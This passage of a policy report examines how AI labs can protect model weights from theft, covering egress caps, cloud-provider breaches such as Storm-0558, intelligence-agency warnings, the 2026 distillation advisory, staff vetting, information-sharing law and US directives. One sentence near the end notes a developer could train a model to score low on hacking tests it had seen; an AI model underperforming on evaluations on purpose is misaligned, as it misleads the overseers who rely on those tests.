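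How much a cap helps depends on how much data normally leaves the system. The figures below are illustrative and assume weights of 2 terabytes (TB), or 2,000 gigabytes (GB).

| | Isolated research cluster | Public service |
|---|---|---|
| Data that must leave each day | Up to 10 GB of results and logs | 1 trillion tokens at 4 bytes each, or 4 TB |
| Lowest cap that permits normal work | 10 GB a day | 4 TB a day |
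| Time to send 2 TB at the full cap | 200 days | 12 hours |

The research cluster's cap gives defenders more than six months to notice a theft. A thief could cut this to 50 days by rounding the weights so that they take up a quarter of the space, though the model would then perform somewhat worse. A competent security team would still have a good chance of noticing the theft in that time.

The same idea gives the public service very little protection. A cap of 10 GB a day would allow only 2.5 billion tokens, or one four-hundredth of its traffic. A cap of 4 TB a day would allow all of the traffic, but that is enough data for two copies of the model. A thief who used the whole allowance would be noticed, because the stolen data would crowd out customers' answers. But if the cap were 10 per cent above normal traffic to allow for busy days, the thief could take the spare 0.4 TB a day without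 affecting customers and finish in five days.

Smaller caps inside the service would help more. Suppose 1,000 groups of servers each hold a copy of the weights and share the traffic equally, each sending out 4 GB a day. If each group's cap were 10 per cent above its normal traffic, a thief who controlled one group could take 0.4 GB a day and would need 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years, to copy the weights. To finish in five days, the thief would have to control all 1,000 groups and take a different piece of the file from each. This is a good reason to put the caps close to the servers and to make it hard to move from one group to the next.

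A 10 GB cap can't apply to the lab's own copying. Each time the lab releases a model, it has to send the full weights to every site that will serve it, and training across several data centres also needs fast links between them. Thieves will look for these uncapped links. The lab can restrict them to encrypted transfers between named machines, but that protection depends on how well the provider controls the network and how well both companies control logins.

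The example suggests that the two sides of the dispute among RAND's experts could each be right about different systems. Guo and Tomlinson similarly suggest only that some high-security AI data centres could slow the traffic at their gateways.

### When the provider is the weak point

In 2023, mistakes by Microsoft exposed customers of its cloud email service, Exchange Online, to an intrusion by a group called Storm-0558. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and private experts, describes the group as affiliated with the Chinese government. The board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is unusually detailed because the board interviewed 20 organisations and Microsoft cooperated fully.

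Storm-0558 had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. A cloud service uses such keys to sign digital passes that show its other systems that a user has logged in. Anyone with the key can make their own passes. Microsoft had planned to retire this key in March 2021 but delayed. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let it work for business and government accounts too, so Storm-0558 could get into essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

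The group read the mail of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. It had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The victims' passwords and login rules didn't stop the group, because the forged authentication tokens bypassed them.

State Department staff, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. They used an alert they had written themselves, which relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium service. Microsoft investigated 46 theories about what had happened, but when the board finished its review nine months later, the company still did not know how or when the group got the key.

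The board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate, partly because other cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked. It also criticised the company for leaving an inaccurate public explanation uncorrected for months after admitting the error to the board. Its recommendations included giving all customers basic logs at no extra charge and updating FedRAMP, the US government's approval scheme for cloud services. Joyce (2024), a member of the board, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that he had since seen Microsoft make a significant effort to improve its basic security.

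Model weights would be harder to steal this way than the email the intruders took. A forged pass to a storage service might get the thief only an encrypted file. But if the provider also manages the encryption key and accepts the same passes for both, the thief could get the key as well. This is the strongest practical reason to keep the key to the weights outside the provider's login system. The breach is also a reason to require full logs in the contract, since the State Department might not have noticed the intrusion without them.

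### Host, investor and rival

The largest cloud providers invest in AI labs and compete with them, as well as renting them computers. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic, and all three also build their own models. A provider that has invested in a lab loses money if someone steals the lab's weights, but because it also competes with the lab, it could gain from learning how the lab works.

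A large provider is unlikely to copy a customer's weights deliberately, because discovery would drive away other customers and bring ruinous lawsuits. A leak of know-how is more plausible. Gekker and colleagues note that when a lab sells its model through a provider's service, the two companies exchange information about how to run large models efficiently. The provider's engineers can't easily forget what they learned when they go back to working on their own company's models. Confidential computing may help, since it lets the provider host a model with less access to the lab's methods.

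Rivalry can also delay warnings. A lab may hesitate to tell a competitor that the lab's defences have failed, and a provider may hesitate to tell a customer that the fault lies in the provider's own systems. Microsoft's slow correction in the Exchange case shows that a provider may hesitate even when the customer is the US government. Contracts can set deadlines for warnings and require the provider to keep the staff who support a lab apart from those who build the provider's competing models.

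Using several clouds makes a lab less dependent on any one provider and gives it an alternative after an outage or a dispute, but it also creates more copies of the weights to protect. If each provider had an independent 3 per cent chance of a breach that exposes the weights, a lab using four providers would have about an 11 per cent chance of at least one such breach. Its security staff would also have to learn four systems, since providers implement security features differently. Gekker and colleagues say the industry lacks a common attestation standard for different chips. Asad and Grunseid's encouraging results are for Intel and Nvidia equipment, so a lab that also uses Google's or Amazon's own chips would need separate evidence for those. A reasonable compromise is to keep the newest weights with the one or two best-protected hosts and send only older models elsewhere.

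A lab can instead build its own data centre. This removes the rival from the building, but the lab must then hire the guards, vet the technicians and secure the management controllers itself. It still buys its accelerators from a handful of companies, and the Foundation for American Innovation observes that this leaves buyers with little power to demand better firmware. The foundation also found that existing standards rarely require enough protection against signals leaking from equipment, except at classified sites. A new site could be safer than a rented one if the lab designs it to protect the weights from the start, but it could easily be worse if the lab builds it in a hurry to get more computing.

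### Data centres under another government's power

A cloud provider has to obey governments as well as its customers. Cloud Security Alliance's *Is Cloud Native Key Management Right for You* warns that a provider's home government may compel it to hand over keys or encrypted data, even when the customer is in another country, and may forbid it to tell the customer. If a US lab uses a US provider, that government is the lab's own. If the data centre is abroad, the host country's government can also question local staff or send armed officers into the building.

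Keeping the keys in its home country gives the lab partial protection. If foreign officials seize a server that is switched off, they get encrypted weights and no key. But a running server already holds the key or the decrypted weights, and officials who take it over would also have the time and physical access that Intel says its protection is not designed to withstand. Confidential computing therefore protects weights well against a curious local administrator but poorly against a hostile host government.

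This makes the choice of model more important than the choice of encryption. A lab can serve customers in a less trusted country from data centres elsewhere, though answers will be slightly slower, or it can install only a model whose theft it could tolerate. Training a frontier model there is much riskier, because the newest weights and the code that produces them would both be on site. The lab also has to consider that a friendly government could become unfriendly during the life of a data centre, although a model loses most of its value to a thief well before the data centre closes.

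### Weights on government machines

Sometimes an AI developer's own government hosts its models. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which works on US nuclear weapons, runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*. This reverses the usual cloud roles by making the developer the outside party.

National laboratories have armed guards and staff with security clearances, which few companies can match. But CSIS, a Washington think tank, warns that the strong protection of their classified networks doesn't cover everything around them. Scientists also use unclassified clusters, shared data stores and cloud tools, and every partner that joins a project gives an intruder another way in. A company that places weights at a national laboratory should therefore ask which network will hold them, since the laboratory's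 reputation for secrecy may come from a different network.

CSIS argues that the combination also means an intruder looking for commercial AI secrets might come across information related to nuclear weapons, or might appear to be looking for it. The added danger could deter some thieves. It could also lead the US government to treat an attempt to steal a company's model as preparation for an attack on US nuclear forces, and respond far more forcefully than it would to a break-in at an ordinary data centre.

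## What can intelligence agencies supply that companies cannot?

An intelligence agency can intercept a foreign spy service's messages, study its hacking tools and check names against secret records of its suspected recruits. Most of this would be illegal for a company. Agencies can use these powers to warn a lab of attacks, run realistic test attacks against it and vet its staff.

On 8 December 2026, NSA said it was collaborating with AI companies because foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting their models, research, and people". The main part of the statement, which appears in Lotz's *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (2026), names no company, incident or service that the agency provides. NSA also had another reason to make the statement, which The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026) linked to reports that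 the agency was considering restrictions on cryptography research. NSA did not say whether it had asked labs to pause that research, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (2026). NSA is well placed to know whether spies are targeting the labs, so its claim is probably true, but it is too general to be of much use to a lab's head of security.

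A lab that wants more help would most obviously turn to NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, which the agency set up in 2023 as the AI Security Center. According to Mitch and colleagues, the centre shares threat intelligence with defence contractors, tests their defences and writes guidance on AI security. On the centre's web page, *Super Intelligence Security Center*, NSA claims "decades-long SI expertise", so "super intelligence" seems to be mainly a new name for AI. NSA defines the centre's field to include protecting models from theft, but the centre's stated purpose covers the government's national security systems and the companies that supply the military. A lab with a Pentagon contract would probably qualify for its services. Other labs might not, although NSA also invites industry in general to work with the centre.

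### Three kinds of warning

Mitch and colleagues divide threat information into strategic, operational and tactical. The table applies their categories to a lab that is guarding weights.

| Kind | What a lab might learn | Who would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | A foreign government has made stealing frontier weights a priority | Executives deciding how much to spend on security |
| Operational | A particular spy service approaches AI researchers by posing as a recruiter | Managers planning defences |
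| Tactical | The web addresses and malware that the service is using this week | Security staff searching the network |

Agencies' biggest advantage is strategic information. The choice between SL4 and SL5 depends on a foreign government's intentions, and the best evidence of those is inside that government. A lab that has to guess could waste billions of dollars or spend far too little. Yet one industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the US government shares too much tactical data, which companies can often get themselves, and too few assessments that would help executives make decisions.

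Labs know more than agencies do about what happens on the labs' own networks. An agency may know that a spy service has sent a researcher a malicious file, but it normally can't look inside an American company's computers to see whether the researcher opened it.

Agencies can also share only what they have collected. The National Intelligence Priorities Framework guides US agencies' efforts by ranking subjects, and Mitch and colleagues recommend checking that it ranks threats to AI labs appropriately. If these threats rank low, agencies might tell a lab that asks that there is no sign of a foreign service targeting it, when hardly anyone has looked.

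### Getting the warning out

Useful intelligence is often classified because the details can reveal its source. If the NSA warned labs about a fake job offer before anyone had received it, the foreign intelligence service behind it could work out that someone was reading its drafts.

One solution is a tearline, a version of an intelligence report with the sources removed. Suppose a secret report says that an informant in a foreign service has seen a plan to approach chip engineers through a fake recruitment firm. The tearline might give only the firm's name and web address and advise labs to check whether staff have been in touch with it. Anyone at a lab can read that and act on it, but they can't tell whether it rests on an excellent informant or a rumour, which makes it a poor basis for an expensive decision.

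The other solution is to give some lab employees security clearances. They can then read the full report, but usually only in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a secure room built to prevent eavesdropping. They can't repeat what they read to colleagues who lack clearances. A cleared security chief might learn that a supplier's equipment is unsafe and have to order its removal without telling the engineers why. Microsoft and Google already take part in classified sharing, while newer labs may have no SCIF and few cleared staff. Anthropic has asked the government to speed up clearances for people in the AI industry.

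A lab probably needs both a few cleared executives, who can judge how solid the intelligence is, and tearlines (versions of reports that omit sensitive sources and methods) for the people who have to act on it.

### Reporting back

A warning becomes much more useful if the labs report what they find. Mitch and colleagues illustrate how this could work with a phishing campaign, in which attackers send fake messages to trick staff into giving up passwords or opening malware:

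1. Intelligence agencies learn of a campaign against AI labs and write a tearline about it.
2. They send the tearline to one lead agency, which passes it to the labs' security teams.
3. Each lab searches its records for the signs of an attack that the tearline describes.
4. Each lab reports the result to the lead agency, even if it found nothing.
5. The lead agency combines the reports, removes the labs' names and sends the findings to the intelligence agencies.
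6. The intelligence agencies send further details to the labs that found signs of the attack.

Reports of finding nothing are useful too. Suppose the agencies warn five labs, and two find the messages while three report finding none. The agencies can then look for something the two have in common, such as a payroll company. If all five find nothing, the intelligence may be out of date or wrong. But if three labs don't reply, the agencies can't tell whether those labs found nothing or never looked.

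Removing names doesn't protect the labs much when there are so few of them. If one of five labs finds an intruder, each of the others has a one in four chance of guessing which lab it was, and a single detail about the victim's cloud provider could reveal the answer. A lab that fears embarrassment in front of its rivals may therefore report late or leave out the most useful details.

This loop is a proposal, and labs' past experience of government information sharing is less encouraging. Mitch and colleagues, who did their interviews in early 2025, report complaints that government information is sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that companies face a confusing number of agencies. These complaints may not be widespread among labs. The study cites an interview with an industry expert on 12 March 2025 and a 2015 report for Congress, and its source for the complaint about tactical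 data is also an interview on 12 March, so one person could have made all of these complaints.

Mitch and colleagues also cite broader evidence from a 2019 survey of North American and British companies by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. Among IT staff whose organisations used threat intelligence, only 15 to 18 per cent named a government sharing programme as their main source. This is a fair measure of how little companies relied on government warnings day to day, but it doesn't capture their value well, because a single call from the FBI could prevent the theft of a lab's weights even if the lab got nearly all its alerts from commercial suppliers.

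More warnings could make a lab less safe, because a small security team that has to read hundreds of them may miss the important one. Mitch and colleagues also point out that companies made little use of several sharing platforms the government had already built.

### A public example: the distillation advisory

The September 2026 advisory on distillation is the best public example of what agencies can tell labs about a foreign campaign. In it, NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) named the six accused companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

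American AI labs reported the campaigns before the government did. In February, Anthropic said that Chinese labs had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google described one attack that used 100,000 queries to Gemini, as Lawfare reports. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo about the campaigns, which Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes. *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026) reports that the administration also planned to share intelligence about the campaigns with American companies.

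The agencies' main contribution in September was combining the separate cases. Anthropic can see what a customer asks Claude, but not what the same customer asks GPT or Gemini. The agencies listed the American models that each Chinese company had copied from, and often the skills it wanted. They said, for example, that Moonshot used large amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. They also said that some companies got access by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers, while others went through cloud platforms, resellers or "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that hide a customer's location.

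Some of this was already public. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that Kratsios had accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 in June. The agencies also drew on companies' disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Readers without clearances can't tell how much of the agencies' information came from the labs and how much from spying.

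The agencies advise watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and for subscriptions with far more traffic than one person could produce. SecureWorld also recommends looking for accounts that behave alike or are active at the same times. It reports that MiniMax switched its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, so a lab should have its monitoring ready before launch day.

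Anthropic's figures imply an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which many honest customers would exceed. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told the Associated Press (2026) that finding the distillers would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". Suppose a lab has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90 per cent of the distillers but also flags 1 per cent of honest customers. The detector would flag 21,600 distillers and nearly 100,000 honest customers. If intelligence about the distillers' payment methods or intermediaries cut the share of honest customers flagged to 0.1 per cent, about two thirds of the flagged accounts would belong to distillers. Apart from the 24,000, these numbers are invented, but they suggest that even a small clue from outside could help a lab a great deal.

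False alarms also matter because the agencies suggest that labs give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them, to make the copied data less useful. SecureWorld points out that a lab could do this to a legitimate heavy user by mistake. Toner (2026), in testimony to the Senate, said that labs have had mixed success in stopping misuse and have to balance prevention against easy access for customers.

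The advisory has weaknesses as intelligence. The agencies published it openly, so the six companies can read it too and now know that a new account should increase its usage slowly. Some dates also don't fit. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but they list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among those models. Anthropic released it only in late September 2025, and R1 had come out early that year. Later versions of V3 might explain the discrepancy, but a lab can't check this without seeing the evidence. The agencies also say the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, a much weaker claim than that it directed them, and SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state direction in the advisory.

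The public warning was also slow. The agencies say the campaigns began by late 2024, but they did not warn the public until almost two years later, seven months after the labs' disclosures. They may have warned the labs privately much earlier.

A comparable warning about weight theft would be harder for the agencies to produce and more valuable to the labs. Distillers have to use the labs' services, so they leave records the labs can study. A spy service that bribes an administrator to copy weights might leave almost no trace inside the company. The first clue could be a message intercepted abroad, which only an intelligence agency would have.

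### Test attacks

A red team attacks a system with permission in order to find its weaknesses. Labs already have their own red teams or hire outside ones, but government teams can add things that are hard to buy. Mitch and colleagues identify three main providers:

- NSA simulates advanced attacks on government networks and can test companies that supply the military.
- CISA has offered free tests to public bodies and private companies.
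- The armed services have their own cyber red teams, which NSA certifies.

Classified knowledge makes these tests more realistic. A commercial team can imitate Chinese or Russian hackers using what past victims have published, and some government teams can also use secret reports about how those hackers work now. This matters most for SL5, because a team with only public knowledge can't properly imitate an OC5 attacker, the most capable class.

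Government teams can also spend longer on a test. CISA spent about eight months testing one civilian federal agency, during which it got into the agency's network and looked for routes to other systems. Commercial tests typically last two to three months. The extra time matters when testing weight security because a patient thief may spend weeks learning who has access, then copy the file slowly enough to stay under an egress limit.

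A lab that wants a test has to give permission, agree on limits and assign staff to work with the testers. It could give the testers a decoy file the same size as the weights, so they can prove a theft is possible without touching the real ones. The testers then report how they got in and list the most urgent repairs first. If the lab agrees, the government can remove the lab's name and share the lessons with other labs. NSA and CISA did something similar in 2023 when they published common mistakes their teams had found at large organisations.

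A red team can prove that a weakness exists by exploiting it, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that a lab is secure, because no realistic red team will match the staff, money and time of an OC5 attacker. An agency may also hold back its best techniques, since using one in a test would reveal it to the lab and might expose it to others. So a lab that withstands an eight-month test can reasonably claim to be better protected than before, but not to have shown that it meets SL5.

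Government testers are also scarce. The military's teams are in high demand and struggle to keep staff, and government efficiency reviews in early 2025 reduced the number of testers at CISA. Labs may also hesitate to let testers in, because they could see trade secrets or customers' data, interrupt research or find embarrassing faults that lead to more government scrutiny. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with a "purple team" exercise, in which the attackers work openly with the lab's defenders. This is less realistic but suits organisations that don't yet trust each other.

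NSA has a leading role in the government's voluntary programme for testing what AI models can do, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. Such testing is different from testing a lab's defences, so a lab could let the agency examine its newest model in detail and still not know whether a foreign service could steal it.

### Checks on staff

Companies can check an applicant's references, qualifications and, within limits, criminal record, but they can't search intelligence files for links to a foreign spy service. The table lists the ways Mitch and colleagues think the government could help.

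| Option | What the government would do | What the lab would learn | Foreign citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full security clearance | Investigate the person's background, then keep monitoring criminal, financial and terrorism records | Whether the person has a clearance | Not eligible |
| Tailored check | Carry out part of that investigation, such as looking for ties to foreign intelligence | An assessment of the risk, for the lab to act on as it chooses | Could be eligible |
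| Name screening | Compare the name with security databases | Pass or fail | Could be eligible |

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which handles most federal clearances, already had a backlog in 2025 and would need new legal powers to offer the tailored checks. Name screening has closer precedents in private industry. Workers who need access to US seaports must pass identity, criminal and terrorism checks. Chemical plants once had to screen staff and visitors against a terrorist watchlist, and this screening found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism.

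The chemical example shows that screening can find people whom the government already suspects. But a lab worried about spies needs a different list from a terrorist watchlist, and a competent spy service would choose someone with a clean record anyway. It could also wait until a researcher had joined the lab and then offer money or threaten their family. Continuous monitoring might reveal sudden debts or an arrest, but probably not a private conversation with a relative abroad.

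Companies also catch some suspicious applicants themselves. In December 2026, Nextgov carried a report that Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models, had flagged nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives to get jobs there. An agency might help most in the few cases where an applicant looks ordinary to the company but appears in a secret file.

Foreign staff are the hardest part of vetting. AI research relies heavily on people born abroad. Those who have become US citizens can get a clearance, but a British or Chinese citizen on a work visa can't. The harm from requiring clearances would depend on how many jobs need one. If only a few dozen people can read the weights, as some of RAND's experts recommended, a lab could fill those posts with cleared citizens and let everyone else use the model through an interface. If the lab also required clearances for anyone who knows its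 training methods, it could lose much of its research staff.

Tailored checks or name screening would let more foreign researchers stay, but mistakes could be very unfair to them. A database might contain old information or confuse two people with the same name. If the lab learns only that someone has failed, it can't tell whether the reason is serious, and the employee has nothing specific to dispute. Labs would need to let staff appeal to someone who can see the file. They would also have to follow employment law, such as California's ban on asking about criminal history in an initial job application.

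### Warnings between labs

A spy service that targets one lab will often try similar methods on the others, so the first lab to notice can protect the rest by warning them. A lab may also tell its peers about a problem that it would hesitate to report to the government. But sharing gives competitors useful information, and the lab may have to admit a failure of its own.

In many industries, companies exchange warnings through an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), which can also explain what a government warning means for its members. WaterISAC, for example, passed the distillation advisory to water utilities two days after it came out. In WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an analyst noted that most of the advice was for AI developers, but suggested that utilities ask their AI suppliers how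 they detect account abuse.

Frontier developers had no ISAC of their own when Mitch and colleagues wrote in 2025. The White House proposed an AI-ISAC in July of that year. Labs could instead have a special group within IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's centre, which already has such a group for data centres. That would probably be quicker, since IT-ISAC already has staff, rules and secure channels. A new body would make more sense if the labs were willing to use it and wanted to discuss threats that other technology companies don't face.

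The labs also have the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members share information on weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities under an agreement announced in March 2025. But the agencies want cloud platforms and resellers to share information as well, because distillers spread their traffic across all of them. In September 2026, SecureWorld judged that competing labs still had no established mechanism for sharing on this scale, and noted that the agencies had not said who should organise it or what legal protection companies would need.

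### The law that protects sharing

A company that passes on details of an attack may worry that customers will sue it over their data, or that regulators will use its report against it. Competitors that agree on which customers to block could also be accused of breaking competition law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is meant to reduce these fears by giving companies legal protection when they share information about cyber threats with one another or with the government, as long as they follow its rules.

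The act has lapsed a handful of times in two years and keeps coming close to expiring, according to *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026). In September 2026, a stopgap funding bill extended it until 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). On 8 December, the House introduced another short-term spending bill, which would fund the government until 19 March and extend the act again.

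Most of those directly affected want a longer renewal. The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multi-year one. Business groups want ten years and have tried to get it through the annual defence bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Banks and utilities are among the industries backing that effort (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The main obstacle has been Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the Senate committee responsible, who insists that any long renewal include a free speech provision, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Democrats will take over the committee in 2027, which may make a long renewal easier.

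Repeated short extensions of the act are a poor basis for the sharing that the agencies want. Labs and cloud providers would need to build automatic systems that compare suspicious accounts every day, and their lawyers might have those systems switched off whenever the act lapsed.

The act may also fit weight theft better than distillation. An attempt to break into a lab's network is clearly a cyber threat, but the act's definition of a threat excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer's terms of service, and the agencies describe distillation partly as a breach of the labs' terms of use. Fake accounts and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards would strengthen the case that the act applies, but a cautious lawyer might still tell a lab to wait. Mitch and colleagues recommended in 2025 that Congress make clear that the act covers AI labs and weaknesses specific to AI. Extending the act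 without changing its text would not resolve the doubt about distillation.

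## Which part of government is in charge?

No single US agency is in charge of protecting model weights. A lab that wants a warning, a test attack or a check on an applicant might have to deal with NSA, CISA, the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence, while CAISI separately tests its models. Two presidents have issued directives on the subject since October 2024, but none requires a lab to accept help. Over the same period, the work has moved from the Commerce Department towards the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

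### From NSM-25 to the directives of June 2026

President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, issued in October 2024, treated model weights as something the government should help protect. It classed them as "critical technical artifacts", meaning information that would make it much cheaper for someone else to recreate or use a model. It told officials to review whether intelligence priorities adequately covered foreign spying on the American AI industry. It also made the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that the Trump administration later renamed CAISI, the government's primary contact for developers that volunteered their models for testing. The memorandum gave orders mainly to the government rather than to companies, according to AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in a database of AI policies.

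President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept the aim but spread the work across more agencies. It recommended that the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies help leading developers protect their technology from hackers and insiders. It also proposed the AI-ISAC, which Homeland Security would lead, and new security standards for AI data centres. These were recommendations, so agencies could act on them at their own pace.

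On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It sets a policy to "protect American ingenuity and intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries", but the tasks it assigns are defending government networks, fixing software flaws, reviewing new models and prosecuting people who use AI to hack. The order doesn't make any official responsible for stopping a foreign state from copying a lab's weights.

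That job appears three days later in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25. The new memorandum is vaguer than NSM-25 in two ways. It no longer names one main contact for testing, and it never mentions weights, referring instead to "America's most cutting-edge AI technologies", which could equally mean chips or data centres.

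The new memorandum also changes intelligence priorities slightly. Under it, the Director of National Intelligence must give priority to collecting information on foreign AI that threatens the United States. Information about how good a Chinese model is would not show a lab whether Chinese intelligence is trying to recruit its engineers. A classified annex may cover such threats, but the public text contains no equivalent of the Biden review.

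Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes the two June directives as a "more cautious, custodial stance" from an administration that had left AI companies relatively unrestricted. This description fits the executive order better than the memorandum, NSPM-11, which is mostly about getting commercial models to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly and has one paragraph on protecting the companies that make them.

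### The partnerships with "willing" companies

That paragraph gave four officials 120 days to act: the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the defence secretary), the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence, and the director of NSA, working through its AI Security Center. They "shall develop partnerships with willing private-sector companies", which may include:

- sharing threat intelligence
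- joint AI red-team exercises
- help with vetting staff
- joint research on security that companies cannot do alone
- better physical and cyber security for data centres
- technical support like that given to defence contractors

The four officials must follow the instruction ("shall"), but companies are free to refuse ("willing"), and the officials can choose what to offer ("may include"). The officials could technically comply by giving one company a monthly briefing. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) likewise says the memorandum "offers" the partnerships.

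The last item on the list could help labs most. In the memorandum, the president instructs NSA to treat even a lab without a Pentagon contract somewhat like a defence contractor. The memorandum uses the word "companies" rather than "developers", so cloud providers could also join, and the work on data centres would achieve little without them.

The four partners do not include CISA or CAISI, two obvious candidates. CISA helps companies defend their networks, but its parent department, Homeland Security, has no part in these partnerships. CAISI already works with the AI labs, but its parent, the Commerce Department, isn't even among the memorandum's addressees. The Energy Department is a less obvious choice than either, though its national laboratories have begun to host commercial models.

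The memorandum doesn't put any of the four officials in charge of the others. It calls for agencies to "coordinate and deconflict engagements with industry partners when practicable", so a lab might still receive four separate offers of help, each with different forms. The sharing loop that Mitch and colleagues proposed in 2025 depended on one lead agency to pass warnings to labs and collect their replies. NSPM-11 orders much of what that loop would need but does not name a lead agency.

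### What the agencies had delivered by the deadline

The 120 days ended on 3 October 2026, and there is little public evidence of what the agencies had delivered by then. The clearest product is the September advisory on distillation. It fits the memorandum, which mentions "malicious distillation attacks", but NSA issued it with CISA and the FBI, neither of which is among the four agencies building partnerships. It was also a public warning, available to companies without a partnership.

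On 8 December, about two months after the deadline, NSA said it was working with AI companies, which is better evidence that partnerships exist. Read cautiously, the statement means that at least some labs were getting help from NSA by then. It doesn't show that labs could get staff vetted or have NSA test their networks by attacking them, which are the parts of the list they would find hardest to buy.

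Some of this silence is sensible, because a published list of partners would reveal to a foreign intelligence service which labs had no help. But the memorandum doesn't require the four officials to report on the partnerships even privately to the White House, though it requires such reports on several other matters. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says Congress may oversee the work. In a closed hearing, Congress could learn how many labs have a partnership and what each has received, without revealing this to attackers.

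### A condition on government business

A different part of NSPM-11 may make some labs less willing. It requires that no company be able to disable, degrade or alter an AI system the military depends on without government approval. It also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, including this one. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the rule as aimed at firms that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology, and says many people see it as a response to the Pentagon's legal battle with Anthropic.

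Agencies can make exceptions to this rule for up to a year at a time. The memorandum lists "threat intelligence sharing" among possible exceptions, which suggests that its drafters saw that ending a contract could also end security cooperation. An agency can still send a simple warning to a company it has no contract with. But if a lab receives red-team exercises or access to classified reports under a government contract, it could lose that help because of a dispute over military use that has nothing to do with theft.

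### The pre-release review

The executive order's main instrument is a voluntary review of new models. The White House text sets out how it should work:

1. NSA and other agencies develop classified tests of how good AI models are at hacking.
2. NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others.
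3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets that definition.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access, so that they can use the model to strengthen critical infrastructure.

This gives NSA the most important technical decision. CISA's director is only one of several people NSA must consult, and the Commerce Department advises on the design of the scheme. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's comparison of the signed order with a draft from May, reports that the draft left the Commerce Secretary out of the consultations.

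The order says that nothing in this part authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so a developer can release a model without asking NSA. In practice, developers may feel less free to do so. *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order "voluntary in form" but points to the substantial machinery it creates. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking skills. A lab might therefore join a voluntary review partly to avoid a compulsory order later.

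The agencies finished the review framework by the order's deadline of 1 August. The White House had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tests and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

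Keeping the tests secret is reasonable, because a developer that had seen them could train a model to score low. There seems to be less reason to keep an unclassified description of a voluntary scheme private. Without it, cloud providers and smaller labs can't tell what joining would involve, and nobody outside the government can tell how the government promises to protect the models it receives.

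### Testing a model and testing its guards

The government had access to some new models before the order. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that let it test their major models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that these agreements did not cover every frontier developer or commit anyone to publish results. The agreements predate NSM-25, so its repeal did not end them automatically.

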